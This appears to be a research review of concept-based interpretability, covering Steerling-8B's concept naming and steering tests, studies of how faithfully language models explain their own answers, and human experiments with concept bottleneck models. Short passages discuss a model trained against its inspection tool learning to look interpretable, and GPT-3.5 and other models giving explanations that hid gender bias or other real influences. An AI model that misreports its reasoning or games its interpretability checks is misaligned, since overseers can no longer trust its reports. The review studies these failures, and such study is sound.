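A language model can invent a fluent name for a meaningless group of tags, so Guide Labs tested the names of 100 concepts. For each concept, they listed the words that were unusually frequent in passages with that label. Nine people read the lists without seeing the concept names, suggested a name for each and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. They judged the words recognisable in 55% of cases, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

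In the second step, eight people rated how well several names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a subject classification | 2.08 |

The automatic names were thus at least as good as people's own. But the 34 concepts are about 0.1% of the list, and Guide Labs says the study does not validate every concept individually. More importantly, the words came from the labelled texts, not from Steerling-8B. The study shows that the names suit the labels, but a unit in the model may still have learned something else.

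Other tests examine the concept units themselves. Steerling-8B gave a passage containing a concept a higher score for that concept than a passage without it 96.2% of the time. Guide Labs also reports a concept loss of 0.002, but a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would score about 0.0022 if the loss is averaged over all 33,732 concepts and a passage has about eight of them. The concept loss uses labels from Atlas, and the passage comparison probably does too, so neither would reveal a mistake that Atlas makes consistently.

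A third test looks at the tokens whose scores each concept raises most. For a concept about publishing, they include "ISBN", "Penguin" and "Press". Mistral rated how well these tokens matched each concept's name and description, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. A 3 means that the tokens partly match but many are off-topic, and a 4 means that most of them match. No loss in the main training run directly tied the concepts to particular words, so the result is evidence that many directions match their names, though it also shows that many match only roughly.

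The discovered concepts have no names until someone examines their top tokens. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes units for British spelling, typing errors, numbers written as words, broken characters and the word "you" in six languages. Few users would think to list these, but a model needs such distinctions to choose the next token. The discovered concepts scored lower on coherence than the named ones (mostly 0.20 to 0.30, against 0.35 to 0.45), using a measure computed from the model's internal numbers, but a language model rated both groups similarly clear and useful.

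### Steering the text

Users can also steer the model by pushing it towards a concept. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that begins a list of things to know "before you start". Steerling-8B continued the prompt with instructions for installing a computer game when it wasn't steered, but steering can lead it to give advice about landlords and tenants instead.

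Nguyen tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the average quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. The typical steered text still expressed its concept only weakly.

The June report compared steering with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. It used 72 concepts and different prompts, so its scores aren't comparable with Nguyen's. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is low if either is low.

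| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, before the final training stage | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept in the prompt, before the final stage | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, before the final stage | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after the final stage | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering made the text express the concepts more strongly than the prompt did, but the text was worse. Before the final stage, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly Guide Labs steered toward them, so the concept layer alone was not enough to make the model controllable.

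Guide Labs then trained the model, in four short phases, to respond when a concept's direction was added to its latent vectors. They rewarded it for activating the matching unit and for choosing words typical of the concept. Better steering after this training shows that the model learned to respond to these directions, but it is weaker evidence that the units had the right meaning beforehand.

Removing a concept has side effects too. When Guide Labs subtracted the publishing concept's contribution from every token's score, publishing words became less likely, but unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoint" became more likely because the concept's contribution to their scores had been negative. The final method therefore subtracts only positive contributions.

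### The claim of inherent interpretability

Soon after the release, a forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected to training the activations to match labelled concepts. It called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model could learn to look interpretable while the listed concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

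The June report doesn't mention the post, but its definition of inherent interpretability amounts to a reply. The definition has five conditions:

- *Nativeness:* the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- *Agreement:* the explanation predicts how the output changes when someone edits those variables, within a set tolerance.
- *Validity:* training has prepared the model for such edits.
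- *Interpretation:* the descriptions of the variables are accurate.
- *Coverage:* the variables account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The agreement condition answers the literal objection. If someone lowers a concept's activation and holds the other parts fixed, including the residual, every token's score changes by exactly the amount the explanation predicts. If the program instead recalculated the residual as the remainder of h, it would restore whatever the edit had removed. Steering is a different operation because it adds the concept's direction inside the transformer. Later layers then process the change, so the displayed contributions don't predict the result.

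The objection is stronger when it concerns what the units mean, because of leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" unit that also carries information about gender. The unit's contribution would be numerically right but its description would be incomplete, so the model would meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth. Other concept bottleneck models run the same risk, and agreement with the training labels can't rule it out.

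The explanation also begins late in the computation, because the concepts appear only after the last of the 32 layers in Steerling-8B's transformer. When asked whether to put all one's savings into one stock, the model recommended diversifying, and the concepts that contributed most to one passage of the answer were "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". The list doesn't show how the transformer got from the question to those activations. Guide Labs acknowledges that its definition covers specific questions about a prediction and doesn't make the whole model understandable.

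Two other features offer partial help. One estimates which words of the prompt mattered, using integrated gradients, the method that Margeloiu and colleagues applied to bird photographs. Its starting point is the blank token used in training, which is a more natural choice than random noise. The other feature retrieves similar passages from the training data. The release announcement described these as data that "drove the output", but the method measures similarity, not influence, as the June report acknowledges.

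### Explanations that a model writes about itself

A user can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. The reply can use whatever concepts suit the question. But like the text generator in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, it may not match the computation that produced the answer, so its faithfulness has to be measured.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, changed one concept in a question at a time. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations often cited age and personal traits but never gender.

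Matton and colleagues measure the faithfulness of a model's explanations by giving each concept in a question two scores. The first is the concept's true effect, which is how much the model's answers change when another language model rewrites the question with a different value for that concept. The second is how often the model's explanations present the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores across concepts, so it is high if the explanations mention influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely.

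They applied the measure to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid the influence of that bias, and others hid the influence of the models' safety measures. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. The method requires the second language model to change one concept without changing others, which it may not always do.

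Training can improve such explanations. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into questions and recorded whether each insertion changed the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned it. For example, the word "secretly" might be added to a question about Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report. If the model's answer changes from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

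Their measure is the correlation between whether an insertion changes the answer and whether the model mentions it. Suppose 100 insertions change the answer and 100 don't. If the model mentions 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, the correlation is 0.6. A model that mentions every insertion, or none, scores zero.

Before training, the correlation was close to zero for two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Cheah and colleagues first trained the models to predict which insertions would change their answers. The models became good at this but still rarely included the information in their explanations. Reinforcement learning that rewarded them for mentioning an insertion only if it had affected their answer raised the correlation to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a set of questions not used in training. But the skill transferred poorly between kinds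 of insertion. A model trained on random words improved little or not at all on phrases that suggested the user's opinion.

A concept layer's advantage is that its list of contributions comes from the numbers used to compute the score. But the list wouldn't necessarily have revealed the bias in the nursing example. If the transformer activated "compassion" more strongly for women, the list would show compassion, and the contributions would still add up exactly. The user would have to swap the candidates' genders to discover the problem, as Matton and colleagues did.

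## Whether the explanations help people

An explanation can describe a model's computation exactly without helping people with a task such as telling two sparrow species apart, so only experiments with people can show whether it helps.

### What counts as help

Suppose a birder working alone identifies 75 of 100 sparrows correctly and a model identifies 80. The birder could also get 80 by copying the model. To do better, the birder has to accept the model's label when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An explanation could help by making the joint decision more accurate, by making people less likely to accept the model's errors, or by making their trust better match how often the model is right. More trust is an improvement only if people trusted the model too little before.

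Whether people say they find an explanation clear or trustworthy is a poor guide to any of these effects, although it is easier to measure. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, much as a CBM lists concepts, and the other showed four similar meals. People trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they noticed the AI's errors more often with the similar meals. In a separate experiment, people only had to predict the AI's answer, which is a common way to test explanations, and they preferred the similar meals.

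Ratings can also miss a serious flaw in the model. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) had 59 people rate a simulated AI that judged whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. Five other pictures explained each decision. The features the AI had used stayed the same in all five, while the rest varied. An instruction video warned that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images. Even so, 40 of the 59 gave about the same rating whether or not the irrelevant background stayed the same, 14 preferred a constant background, and only five preferred a varied one. Most of them would probably not have objected to a "striped chest" unit that relied on reeds.

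Some people give a model's explanations good ratings even when they received none. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked Blackjack players to rate the explanations of a model that advised them. Players who saw only the accurate model's suggested moves gave an average rating of 0.74 out of 1, the same as some groups that could inspect and change its concepts.

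*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports that dermatologists were more confident and trusted the system more with concept explanations than with a conventional AI. This doesn't show that the explanations improved their diagnoses.

### Phishing emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the studies that measured decisions, with 705 participants across two experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people had to tell apart two real species, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow.

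The researchers expected people to be familiar with emails but to find the email concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", open to interpretation. The sparrows were unfamiliar, but the bird concepts, such as "warm-coloured eyebrow", "striped chest" and "crested head", were easier to check. Two of the researchers labelled the items separately and agreed on 74% of the email concepts and 90% of the bird concepts.

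Each model had six concepts and a linear label predictor, which the researchers trained independently of the encoder. Each participant judged ten items without finding out whether the answers were right, and the model was right on eight of the ten. The groups differed in the support they received:

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows | Sparrows the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
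| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and concepts that participants could change | 83% | 83% | 89% |

On the emails, all three supported groups were significantly more accurate than the group without support, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. On the sparrows, the two groups that saw concepts were significantly more accurate than the group without support, while the label-only group was not. The differences between the concept groups and the label-only group were not significant either, so this doesn't show that concepts are better than a label alone. The best groups scored only about three points above the 80% that someone would have scored by always copying the model.

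The instructions may also account for part of the concepts' benefit. Participants in the two concept groups read a description of each feature and learned which answer it indicated, such as a striped chest for a Savannah sparrow. In the sparrow experiment, the other groups received only three example photographs of each species. A group given the descriptions but no model would have separated the effect of the instructions from that of the model's explanations.

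Another weakness of the sparrow experiment is that Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of its recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, compared with 9% in the email experiment. Of the 196 people who failed a check, 130 were in the group without support. Those who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the model's help look smaller than it was. The researchers also assigned the last 151 recruits non-randomly to fill the groups, but the results were the same when they analyzed only the first 400.

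### When the model was wrong

On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its label. This difference is the study's best evidence that concepts help people resist a model's errors, but it was barely significant (p = 0.047). The group that could also change the concepts did not do significantly better than the label-only group.

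The sparrow results gave no such evidence. When the model was wrong, people who could change its concepts were right 60% of the time. The averages in the table imply about 50% for people who could only look at the concepts, 55% for people who saw only the label, and 70% for people who had no support. Rounding makes these three estimates uncertain by about five points. None of the differences was significant, but they suggest that a wrong label misled people even when the concepts were shown beside it.

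### Who changed the concepts

People who could change concepts were more likely to change those that disagreed with the reference labels than those that agreed. The rates were 22% and 9% on the emails, and 33% and 5% on the sparrows. The email figures are harder to interpret because language models produced the reference labels, and some participants who changed a "correct" concept may have had good reason to.

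Many wrong concepts stayed uncorrected, partly because about a third of the participants never changed a concept (31 of 87 on the emails and 30 of 86 on the sparrows). The rest corrected roughly a third of the wrong email concepts and half of the wrong sparrow concepts.

Changing concepts was associated with better decisions only on the sparrows. Participants judged sparrows correctly 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% of the time when they hadn't. On the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. But participants chose when to change concepts, so the sparrows for which they did may have been easier for them to judge.

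Bogani and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the people who never changed a concept. This raised the interactive group's accuracy on the sparrows from 83% to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). It is the only overall comparison in which concepts did better than a label alone. The comparison is unfair because the people who remained had chosen to use the feature and may have been more motivated, while the label-only group still included its least engaged members.

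The researchers acknowledge this problem but doubt it explains the whole difference, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement on the emails. That is reasonable, but effort could matter more on an unfamiliar task. A stronger test would require everyone in the interactive group to check the concepts.

The display may have limited how much people could learn from the concepts. It showed each concept as a blue or grey box, but the label predictor received a continuous value, so the same boxes could lead to different predictions. The instructions included a warning about this.

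### Confidence and trust

Concepts had little effect on people's confidence. On the emails, confidence didn't differ between the groups. On the sparrows, people who could change concepts had a median confidence of 4 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3 for people without support, but they were not significantly more confident than the label-only group.

Overall trust in the model didn't differ significantly between the supported groups in either experiment. Bogani and colleagues found one difference when they again left out the people who never changed a concept. Those who remained agreed less than the label-only group that the system could do the task better than a novice. On a seven-point scale, their median ratings were 3.5 against 4 for the emails and 4 against 5 for the sparrows.

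Lower trust isn't necessarily more appropriate. People without support scored 76% and 73%, while the model got 80% of its items right, so the statement was true.

Wrong concepts can also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, among people who could only look at the concepts, each wrong one lowered their odds of following a correct prediction by an estimated 28%. There was no such drop among people who could change the concepts. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but the effect within each group was not, and no photograph had more than two wrong concepts.

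### How many concepts people can use

Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts partly because of an earlier study, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 125 people looked at pictures and marked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts were present. A program used their answers to score four possible classes, and the participants then guessed which class a model had predicted. Another group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

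| Explanation | Median time per picture | Share of present concepts recognised | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer and recognised a smaller share of them. The concepts helped people identify the model's prediction barely more than the example pictures did. Predicting a model's output is the kind of task that Buçinca and colleagues found misleading. But the recognition results matter for any model that people are supposed to correct, because someone who overlooks 43% of the concepts in a picture may switch off many that are there.

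Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, compared with 112 in the usual CBM for CUB. They base this limit mainly on a second task, in which people chose how long they wanted explanations to be after seeing how much of the model's behaviour each length could account for. 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Recognition had already fallen with 16 concepts, so the limit of 32 better reflects what people will accept than what they can handle well.

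The pictures used to define the concepts also affect the explanations people read. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene-recognition network with two collections of labelled pictures. The main concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with one collection, and "plaything" and "road" with the other. For 32 concepts found in both collections, the two sets of concept activation vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.08 (identical directions would give 1). These were post-hoc explanations, but some frozen-backbone CBMs get their concept directions in the same way.

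Some concepts were also harder for a network to recognise than the class they were meant to explain. On a scale that adjusts for how common each item is, simple classifiers scored 39.9% for toilets, 18.8% for showers and 11.1% for bathtubs, while the scene network scored 43.3% for bathrooms. On the bird dataset CUB, the median score was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that such explanations are suspect, since a network that struggles to find bathtubs probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by them. They recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. This rule is too strict for a CBM, which can combine many unreliable concepts into a fairly reliable label. But the CBM's users would often see a correct label beside several wrong concepts, and the exploratory sparrow result suggests this could make them reject the label.

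### Doctors and game players

The other studies of decisions and performance are smaller or have weaker controls. In one of Furby and colleagues' two studies, 12 participants with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with the help of a CBM that was right on 70% of them. Participants who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time and those who didn't 78.0%. With so few people, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and it had no comparison group without concepts.

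On images where participants changed no concepts, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, which Furby and colleagues interpret as too much trust. On images where they did change concepts, they agreed with its first prediction only 65.6% of the time. The researchers suggest that changing concepts helped people judge how far to trust the model. The doubt could also have come first, since people are more likely to change concepts when they already doubt a prediction.

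The second study had 104 Blackjack players in eight groups of 13. Half the groups received advice from a model that chose the best move 98.9% of the time in tests, and half from one that did so 81.3% of the time. Seeing the concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, raised the share of best moves players made from 84.6% to 91.0% with the better model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the worse one (p = 0.042 for both together). Letting players change the concepts did not significantly raise the share further, and 29 of the 52 players who could change them never did.

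Corrections also helped less in these studies than in simulations that use a dataset's own labels. People's changes usually made the concept values more accurate, but mostly didn't improve the model's predictions. One reason is that many changes weren't meant as corrections. Furby and colleagues classified 45 of the experts' 93 changes as adjustments that could reflect uncertainty or a test of how the model would respond. Bogani and colleagues point out that the continuous sliders may have added to the confusion, because it is unclear what setting a yes/no concept to 0.6 means.

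*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) tested concept explanations as a teaching tool. People played a game, watched an expert program play it, and then played again without help. In Connect 4, an explanation might be that a move "provides center dominance and creates a three-in-a-row". Players who received such explanations improved more than those who received none or were told only the recommended move. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, many concepts apply at every moment. The full explanations didn't help players there, but a version that left out less urgent concepts and grouped repeated steps did.

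Each condition had only 15 players, for a total of 75 in Connect 4 and 105 in Lunar Lander. The score also rewarded moves based on the concepts named in the explanations, so some of the improvement may not have helped people win. A separate model matched explanations to the moves, so the study tests how useful concepts are to a learner, but not whether a CBM is a good assistant.

The best evidence from doctors comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), in which 76 dermatologists each judged whether the lesions in 16 images were melanomas or harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy, which weights melanomas and moles equally, was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with added concept explanations (p = 0.013). With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.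 They all judged the same images first without the explanations and then with them, so some of the gain could come from practice or a second look.

### Where concepts have helped, and where nobody has looked

Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs are most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, when the concepts are easy to check, and when people actively use them. The sparrow results fit this, but the sparrow and email tasks differed both in how familiar they were and in how clear their concepts were. An experiment with unfamiliar emails or vague bird concepts would be needed to tell which difference matters.

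The email, sparrow and skin lesion tasks each had two possible answers. With 200 species to choose from, people would be less certain and might gain more from help, but the model would need more concepts than people can reliably check. Showing only the few concepts that matter for the current picture might solve this, as the filtered explanations did in Lunar Lander, but nobody has tested this on a task with many classes. Language models are harder still. Steerling-8B can have 160 concepts active for a single token, and the people who judged its concept names were not using them to make decisions.

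None of these experiments was designed to test whether people notice when the model detects a concept from the wrong evidence. In the sparrow experiment, participants could see that "striped chest" was wrong when the bird had no stripes, but they couldn't tell from the blue and grey boxes whether the model had relied on reeds.
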